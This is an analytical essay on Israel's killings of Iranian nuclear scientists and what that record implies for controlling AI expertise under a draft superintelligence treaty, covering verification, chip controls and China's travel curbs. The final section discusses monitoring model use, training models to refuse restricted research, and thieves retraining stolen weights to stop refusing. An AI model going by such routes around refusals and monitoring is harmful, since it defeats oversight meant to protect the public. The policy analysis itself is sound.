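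In May 2026 the Institute estimated how long Iran would need to make a nuclear weapon, as Vilches Arguello describes in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Before June 2025 Iran could probably have made one in under six months. After the second round of strikes, the Institute rated Iran's chance of success as low even over one or two years, because Iran had lost equipment, buildings and people. American intelligence agencies reportedly saw no such delay.

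The Institute's evidence is good on who the men were and weaker on which of their skills nobody else in Iran has. It draws on the stolen archive, sanctions notices and academic papers, and sometimes on unnamed Western officials quoted by another think tank. Other writers claim much more. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We’ll Go No More Enriching* cites an Israeli estimate that possibly fewer than forty people had the combined knowledge to turn enriched uranium into a weapon, and later reduces the number to perhaps a dozen. It adds that, as far as anyone knows, none of the dead men's knowledge survived in writing. That is hard to believe of managers who agreed in 2003 to document everything they had done. A Washington Post column, summarized in Ynet News' *Iran’s ‘doomsday’ weapons designed to paralyze Israel*, reported that Israel had killed nearly all of Iran's first- and second-tier physicists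 within hours. Israel's planners had started with about 100 names.

The best-known statement of the opposing view is the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), which Kelsey Davenport wrote in the war's second week. Davenport argues that Iran will keep the expertise for a bomb and probably the key materials too. Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Even if American troops seized all of it, Iran would still have uranium enriched to lower levels, probably some surviving centrifuges, and people who could build more centrifuges, convert the uranium to metal and make the explosive package.

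Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would eventually finish the job. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, thought material mattered most and the rest was reasonably well known. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, told FRONTLINE that the deaths had "zero impact" because the men were university lecturers. The president of Shahid Beheshti University was more believable when he admitted that they had left a gap that would take time to fill.

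The two sides are partly discussing different bomb designs. Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran could in theory build a simple gun-type weapon within one to two years of the war's end. A gun-type weapon fires one piece of uranium into another and needs no precisely timed explosives, so the loss of implosion experts affects it least. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had rejected this design as too easy.

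The simpler design needs more uranium. The Hiroshima bomb, which was of this type, contained about 64 kilograms enriched to roughly 80 percent, or some 51 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's 440 kilograms at 60 percent contain 264 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for five such bombs if Iran could recover all of it and enrich it further without losses. Davenport uses a figure of about 40 kilograms of the 60 percent material for each warhead, and at that rate the same stock would make eleven. Iran could therefore make up for lost skill with extra uranium, but first it would have to dig the uranium up and get centrifuges running again. In May the Institute saw no sign that Iran was enriching. For the next year or two, those obstacles probably protect Iran's enemies more than the deaths of the designers do. The deaths matter more if Iran wants a warhead small enough for a missile.

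Davenport also warns that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise to other states or to armed groups. The warning applies mainly if the government collapses or serious internal disorder breaks out, neither of which has happened. Davenport names no scientist who has sold expertise this way. Governments feared the same thing after the Soviet Union broke up and after the invasion of Iraq, and found few cases. It is better documented that Iranian scientists have sought help abroad. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected with SPND secretly visited Russian institutes at least twice in 2024 to obtain laser technology for simulating an implosion without a test.

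The political scientists Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but probably will not destroy it, and they do not estimate the delay. It would be hard to estimate, because states attack the programmes they fear most and usually sabotage, sanction or bomb them as well. Zarka maintains that Iran would have had a bomb long ago without its many setbacks. But in the years of the motorcycle bombs, American and Israeli malware was also wrecking about 1,000 centrifuges, and nobody can say how much either achieved alone.

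### Whether scientists are lawful targets

The law of war forbids deliberately killing civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Members of the armed forces do not have this protection. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross treated designing and producing weapons as too indirect to count as direct participation. Some of the experts it consulted wondered whether that should hold for someone whose knowledge might decide a war, citing the nuclear scientists of the Second World War.

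The answer may differ from man to man. Abbasi-Davani had joined the Revolutionary Guards after the 1979 revolution, and Mohammadreza Seddighi Saber was reportedly one of its senior officers. FDD (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, describes Mansour Asgari, another of the eleven, as a member of the armed forces. Others may have had no military status beyond advising SPND. Laurie Blank, an expert on the law of war, told the Associated Press that outsiders did not know enough about the men's work to reach a conclusion. The killings before 2025 are harder to defend on any of these grounds, because Israel and Iran were not openly at war.

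Even when a target is lawful, the attacker may not cause excessive harm to civilians nearby, and many people died because they lived near a scientist. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist, lived three floors below Tehranchi in a block called the Professors' Complex. He told FRONTLINE that the strike killed his daughter, his son-in-law and his grandson. Seddighi Saber survived an attack on the first night that killed his 17-year-old son, but he died in a second strike eleven days later. The second strike killed nine people in all, injured 33 and destroyed four homes, according to a local official quoted by Airwars.

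The Israeli commander said that the planners had done everything possible to limit such deaths. That claim is hard to reconcile with the method, since they chose to attack apartment buildings at night because the scientists would be at home, when the other residents would be home too.

Zarka defends the killings by arguing that Israel targeted the men for personally working on a weapon, not for knowing physics. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, calls them legitimate targets because they were helping a government that wanted to eliminate Israel develop the means to do so. He adds that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the scientists of the Manhattan Project. This is probably true, but it shows the problem with the argument, because any country that feels threatened by American or Israeli weapons could call the people who design them legitimate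 targets. Even the Irregular Warfare Initiative, which supports the campaign, expects adversaries to cite the killings as a precedent.

In June 2025, Podvig asked where the killing would stop and whether physics students would be next. Zarka addressed that kind of worry by distinguishing between studying physics and building a bomb. That distinction is much harder to apply to a policy of attacking people who might one day replace the scientists who were killed.

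### Fear among the survivors

Killing a weapons designer may matter less than frightening his potential successors. During the June 2025 war, Israel threatened a much larger group of scientists on social media and offered rewards to informants. The Institute thinks that any Iranian considering secret weapons work must now assume that a colleague may betray him and that his family may die with him. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News that successors might be less willing to take part, though he said the campaign's full effect was unclear.

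According to Al Majalla, Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas in Tehran and on the northern coast, and replaced those who taught at universities. Some students must have lost their most experienced teachers as a result. These measures show that the government was afraid for its scientists, but they don't show that the scientists refused to work, and there is no public evidence of how many have refused.

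The known careers suggest that the attacks did not deter scientists. After the attempt on his life in 2010, Abbasi-Davani became head of Iran's atomic energy agency, and shortly before his death he said on television that he would work on a bomb if asked. Fouladvand lost his wife in June 2025, and reports of his own death nine months later still described him as SPND's head of research. Both were committed senior men, and a graduate student with other prospects might well decide differently. But an Iranian physicist who wanted to quit would have to refuse his own government or leave his country, whereas the German rocket engineers whom Israel attacked in Egypt could go home to safe jobs.

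Agahi recommends redirection, as in the former Soviet Union, but redirection there relied on governments that let Americans pay their scientists. The Irregular Warfare Initiative proposes tempting Iranian scientists to defect, which would not require Tehran's permission. Some targeted scientists might accept, provided they believed that the states that had killed their colleagues would protect them.

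### Whether the killings made Iran want a bomb more

Jordan and Whitlark warn that killing scientists can turn them into martyrs, rally support for the government and increase its desire for nuclear weapons. The strongest evidence is Iran's 2020 enrichment law, because Iran adopted it within days of a single killing and then implemented it. But the law does not prove that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, because enriching uranium gave them something to bargain with as well as a shorter route to one.

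The effect of the later killings is almost impossible to isolate, because since June 2025 Iran has also lost its main enrichment plants, its supreme leader and much of its military command. Any of these losses might persuade a government that it needs a nuclear deterrent. Al Majalla argues that the case for a bomb has grown stronger under attack. That seems plausible, but it is inferred from Iran's situation, not from any known decision by its leaders. Before the war of February 2026, Iran's leaders offered to dilute their uranium enriched to 60 percent, which a government rushing to build a bomb would not normally do. The IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, so if Iran's leaders have changed their minds since then, inspectors would have difficulty detecting it.

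## How far the record applies to AI know-how

Some researchers want governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would limit the computing power that developers could use to train AI and ban research that makes AI more capable. As precedents for controlling researchers, the paper cites the Alsos mission, Paperclip and the centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work.

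None of those precedents involved two undefeated great powers restricting their own scientists. Under the draft, each government would have to outlaw part of the work of its leading technology companies and let its main rival check that the work had stopped. The drafters admit that the political will for this does not exist. At their presidents' meeting in September 2026, the two governments did agree to start a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site.

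### What AI researchers know

Much of AI know-how is public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of 2024. Other researchers had described these innovations in papers that anyone can read. Even if a government watched every AI researcher, that knowledge would remain public.

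Companies keep other methods secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that these algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, shows how valuable a small idea can be. Google researchers published it in 2017, and an engineer in the field could have grasped the outline in a short conversation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If Google had kept it secret, an employee who changed jobs could have taken it without copying any files.

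Data recipes are the methods for choosing, cleaning and mixing the material a model learns from, including the practice tasks it attempts during training. An engineer can describe a recipe in conversation, but nobody can memorize the data, so a thief would have to copy it.

The most tacit part of AI know-how is the judgement of people who run large training projects. Experienced engineers whom Scher cites report that many ideas work well in small experiments but disappoint at scale. Somebody has to decide which ideas are worth an expensive test. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a leading model. This is not far above the fifty to seventy good bomb designers that American weapons laboratories counted in the late 1980s. Both estimates come from insiders, who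 may overrate how rare their own skill is.

Still, tacit knowledge is probably a smaller share of the know-how in AI than it was in weapons. Iran's technicians could not learn from a drawing that they needed to wear gloves, whereas a training program is already written in a form a computer can run. Engineers who obtained a rival's code, data and chips could repeat its work fairly exactly, though they would have more trouble deciding what to try next.

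### How many people matter

Scher and colleagues estimate the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They counted 2,708 contributors named across the announcements of six models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish such lists. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The makers of AI chips and chip-making equipment employ around a million people, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to the most advanced work.

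| Group | People |
|---|---|
| German physicists detained at Farm Hall | 10 |
| Iranian scientists on Israel's first list before June 2025 | About 100 |
| People Luan would trust to run a leading AI project | Fewer than 150 |
| Iraqi weapons experts identified by American redirection officials by August 2004 | 400 to 500 |
| Specialists who entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes by 1952 | 642 |
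| German specialists deported in Osoaviakhim | 2,552 |
| Iraqis UNSCOM had interviewed or identified | More than 3,500 |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People attending the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |

The leading AI companies therefore employ only somewhat more people than UNSCOM had on file. A large government could easily keep track of 5,000 people. But the Soviet Union controlled the zone from which it deported its 2,552 specialists, and the Iraqis all worked for one state. AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries, and many could move to another.

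AI experts may also be easier to replace than bomb designers, who took perhaps ten years to train fully. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, much of China's top AI talent emerged after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. If a country can produce leading researchers in under four years, a list of today's experts will soon be out of date, and the 70,000 conference-goers are a better guide to who might matter next.

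### What the draft agreement would require

The draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or individual computer calculations. Inspectors would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in just over four years, so a developer could train it without telling anybody.

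The agreement would prohibit restricted research, which would include work on better ways of training general-purpose AI and of spreading training across many small sites. It could also include the design of more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, publishing or teaching any of this research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

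The Allies drew a similar line in Germany in 1946, when they prohibited applied nuclear physics but allowed most fundamental research. The line is harder to draw in AI, because a method invented for analysing proteins may also improve a chatbot. The drafters would let an international technical body interpret the categories and change them as the field changes. This is probably unavoidable, but a researcher could start a project legally and find it banned a year later. West Germany failed to define forbidden work precisely enough for a court even for rocket research.

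Each country would have an agency that stayed in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalized violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted work, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors inside organizations such as former AI laboratories. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and employment confidentiality clauses could not stop anyone from reporting a violation.

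An expert on language models who lost their work could move to one of the permitted applications, whereas a rocket engineer in occupied Germany often had no legal use for his training. Paying researchers to move would cost more than it did in Russia. American redirection programmes there spent roughly $10,000 per scientist, which would hardly interest an engineer at a leading AI company.

The draft would allow countries, as a last resort, to sabotage AI projects, seize chips and bomb facilities, but it does not list killing or abducting researchers. It cites Israel's strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Israel also killed scientists in that campaign, so a government that relied on the precedent could easily go further than the draft proposes.

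### Interviews, whistleblowers and prison

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking that research has stopped or making violations less likely. Eight, including interviews, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations, are aimed at secret projects. Twelve, such as automatic code checks and monitoring software on employees' computers, would apply to organizations that had declared themselves. Five concern the use of registered chips, and three would limit the spread of algorithms, data and research-capable AI.

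Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective. Experience in Iraq suggests they were too hopeful about interviews. Both their paper and the draft agreement suggest that a researcher's home government might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect an American engineer from Chinese officials seeking trade secrets, or a Chinese engineer from American recruiters, but it would also put a government minder in the room.

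The harm a minder does depends on who is breaking the rules. If a company is hiding work from its own government, a minder from that government also wants the truth and may help to get it. If the government is running the secret project, a denial made in front of its minder is almost worthless as evidence. The three main threats Scher considers are secret state projects, established AI companies and rogue researchers.

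He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find secret projects. His model is an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards and asylum also tempt people to make false claims, as the informant Curveball did about Iraq's mobile laboratories, so investigators would need tips they could check. Inspectors can easily confirm a report of a warehouse full of chips once they get inside, but a report that five colleagues are working on a forbidden idea is much harder to confirm.

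Inspectors might have difficulty getting into a suspected site. The draft gives a country 24 hours to admit them, but only after the treaty's executive council has approved the inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The drafters also expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services, which would help identify a suspicious building but could not make a country let inspectors in.

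Scher thinks criminal penalties would greatly reduce restricted research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. He informally estimates that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. For a workforce of 5,000, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 full-time researchers. The upper figure is more people than Luan thought could be trusted with a leading project, although hiding and a shortage of chips would make them less productive.

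The estimate also depends on the state enforcing its own law. The threat of prison may deter an engineer from joining an illegal start-up, but not from obeying a ministry that promises him immunity. Scher suggests that world leaders declare secret AI work a serious offence even for people who are following orders. This might encourage some officials to refuse or to report what they had seen, but few would rely on it in a country that punishes disobedience severely.

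Scher warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. This risk is small for whistleblower channels but much larger for monitoring software and controlled workplaces, which a government could use to find critics as well as violators. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that tracking researchers could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism because the winner might gain unrivalled power. That argument is reasonable if the alternative is a race and the agreement would stop it, though it is less reassuring for researchers in countries that already watch their scientists closely.

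### Whether controlling chips can replace controlling people

If AI research depends on large numbers of specialized chips, governments could control the chips and mostly leave the researchers alone. This would resemble the usual approach to nuclear weapons, which concentrates on controlling uranium and plutonium.

Barnett tested the idea on his 36 innovations. For each one, he estimated how many operations the published experiments used and how powerful their hardware was. About half would have been possible on fewer than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies were using in 2024. A limit on total operations, set at the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, would also have ruled out only about half. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

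The transformer is another example of an important idea that took little computing power to develop. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> a second, so a single chip could repeat them in roughly eleven hours at full speed. The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A team could have developed about half of the innovations Barnett studied on that hardware.

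These figures probably understate the computing that research needs. Barnett counted published successes, so he missed failed experiments and the methods that closed companies keep secret. Many of the papers tested an idea only on small models. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computing, the number of operations used has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on current trends the typical innovation of 2028 would involve hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers with few chips would learn to use less computing, so some innovations that used large clusters could probably have been made without them.

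Even if a secret team with eight chips produced a list of promising ideas, it could have no reliable way to pick the right ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with one without the improvements made since 2017, training both at several sizes. Its results suggest, as Scher notes, that some of the most important improvements depend on scale, so they may not help a small model as much as a large one, or vice versa.

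Chip controls can therefore help a good deal in the later stages. Inspectors who review the code for large training runs could look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A secret group would then have trouble using its discoveries on a big, registered cluster. The check would fail if the group or its government also had a large hidden data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

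The comparison with uranium is also limited because a bomb needs roughly as much fissile material now as it did in 1945, while the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as researchers find better methods. A research ban is partly meant to keep chip controls working, much as American officials tried to keep Zippe's centrifuge secret because it made enrichment plants small enough to hide.

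### How companies and states already restrict researchers

No treaty limits what AI researchers may work on, but some already face limits on where they can work, which companies impose mostly through contracts and lawsuits. California, where several of the largest American AI companies are based, does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so an engineer there can usually join a rival immediately. Britain allows them, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some departing staff there not to work for competitors for up to a year, which is a long time in AI. Paying people not to work denies their expertise to rivals, as the British officials who ran Matchbox also sought to do.

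Trade-secret law works best when someone has taken files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded confidential documents about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while he had secret ties to Chinese companies. The uploads gave prosecutors evidence they would have lacked if he had instead remembered a useful method and described it to someone.

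China has gone further. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun to require some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. According to ThePrint, officials now also restrict people in private companies, chosen for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. Newtalk, summarizing a second Bloomberg article, reports that by late September the authorities had told some AI and semiconductor executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips. This is not a complete ban, and the number of families affected is unclear.

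A separate regulation took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's unofficial translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), says that ministries may stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. They must normally give him written reasons, but may withhold them when national security is involved. Han Kun (2026), a law firm, interprets this narrowly and says that a person's occupation or employer is not enough for a ban. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. The approval system that Bloomberg describes seems to reach further than the published regulation, since it covers people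 whom nobody has accused of anything.

China has also restricted the transfer of know-how through people. Its rules on overseas investment, which took effect on 1 July, forbid investors to transfer banned technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders or arranging training, according to The Jerusalem Post. These rules would cover a project like the German submarine office in The Hague, which the Treaty of Versailles did not cover. American export law similarly requires a licence before an American organization shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States.

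Meta's purchase of Manus shows why Beijing worries about whole teams as well as individuals. Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, sold itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the deal, and the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. Meta has started to separate the two businesses, but its engineers will still know whatever they learned from their Manus colleagues.

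Travel limits can keep an expert from taking a job in California, but they do little to stop him from sending an idea by encrypted message. They also give younger engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough for the list. Bloomberg raises the possibility of such early departures, and the German experience makes it plausible, since the Allied ban on aircraft research helped drive Kurt Tank and dozens of colleagues to Argentina.

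The restrictions on families would also weaken the draft agreement's protection for whistleblowers. Iraqi scientists were afraid to talk abroad partly because of the relatives they would leave behind. China would be one of the agreement's two leading members, and a Chinese engineer whose wife needs official permission for a holiday could not easily take her along to claim asylum.

### Expertise held in models

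Every earlier attempt to control weapons expertise dealt with people and their documents. AI systems now do part of AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. By the same estimate, Claude did not lead about three quarters of the work, so a rival with a copy of the model would still have needed good researchers, though perhaps fewer.

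This has made an assumption in the draft agreement out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. They hoped to stop development before that changed, because once it did, monitoring the training of new models would no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing ones, which the drafters expected to be more intrusive.

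A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Holding them in memory to run the model at its usual precision would require at least nine H100 chips, fewer than the 16 that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. DeepSeek-V3 is an old model that could not replace a research team. The leading companies do not publish the size of their models, so a stolen copy of a current one might need considerably more hardware.

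Some of these properties make control easier. A company can keep the weights in a guarded data centre, as Scher and Thiergart propose, and let people use the model only remotely. It can record all the model's inputs and outputs and search those records for restricted research. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A model has no relatives for the police to threaten, and another government cannot obtain it unless somebody copies it. The owner can also delete a model, whereas the Allies in Germany and the inspectors in Iraq could not erase what a scientist knew.

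Developers might train models to refuse restricted research. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of work would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Scher wrote in June 2026 that methods for removing a skill from a model, or making it refuse to use the skill, were still not robust. Someone who stole the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

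Theft is the strongest reason to expect control to become harder. Scher doubts that the security of AI companies would withstand a well-resourced state. Once the Americans had taken von Braun to Texas, the Soviet Union could not have him too, but a spy who copies a model leaves the original in place, and its owner may never notice. The thieves can then run as many copies as they have chips for.

Stolen weights could also be more useful than stolen drawings. Libya bought centrifuge designs from A. Q. Khan's network but could not use them. A model capable of research could explain a method, write the code and help correct mistakes, so the thief would need much less skill. Scher says that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but that computing power alone will be enough once models are sufficiently capable.

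If a government replaced most of the researchers on a secret project with copies of an AI model, fewer people would know about the project, which would weaken the mechanism that Scher rates most highly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project. With 1,000 members, at least one report is almost certain. The chance falls to 63 percent with 100 members and about 10 percent with ten. The government could therefore keep a large programme almost as secret as a small one.

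Waiting for the expertise to decay would not help either. After two generations, a stored model would work as well as on the day someone saved it, provided a computer could still run it.

Control is likely to be easier while a model stays in a guarded data centre, and much harder once a copy has escaped or a developer has published the weights. Inspectors can question a scientist who has changed sides, and his new employer can lose him. With a copied model, inspectors would have to find every set of chips that could run it. Governments that wanted to limit this kind of expertise would do best to secure the weights before a model can do the research, a point that Anthropic estimates is already close.
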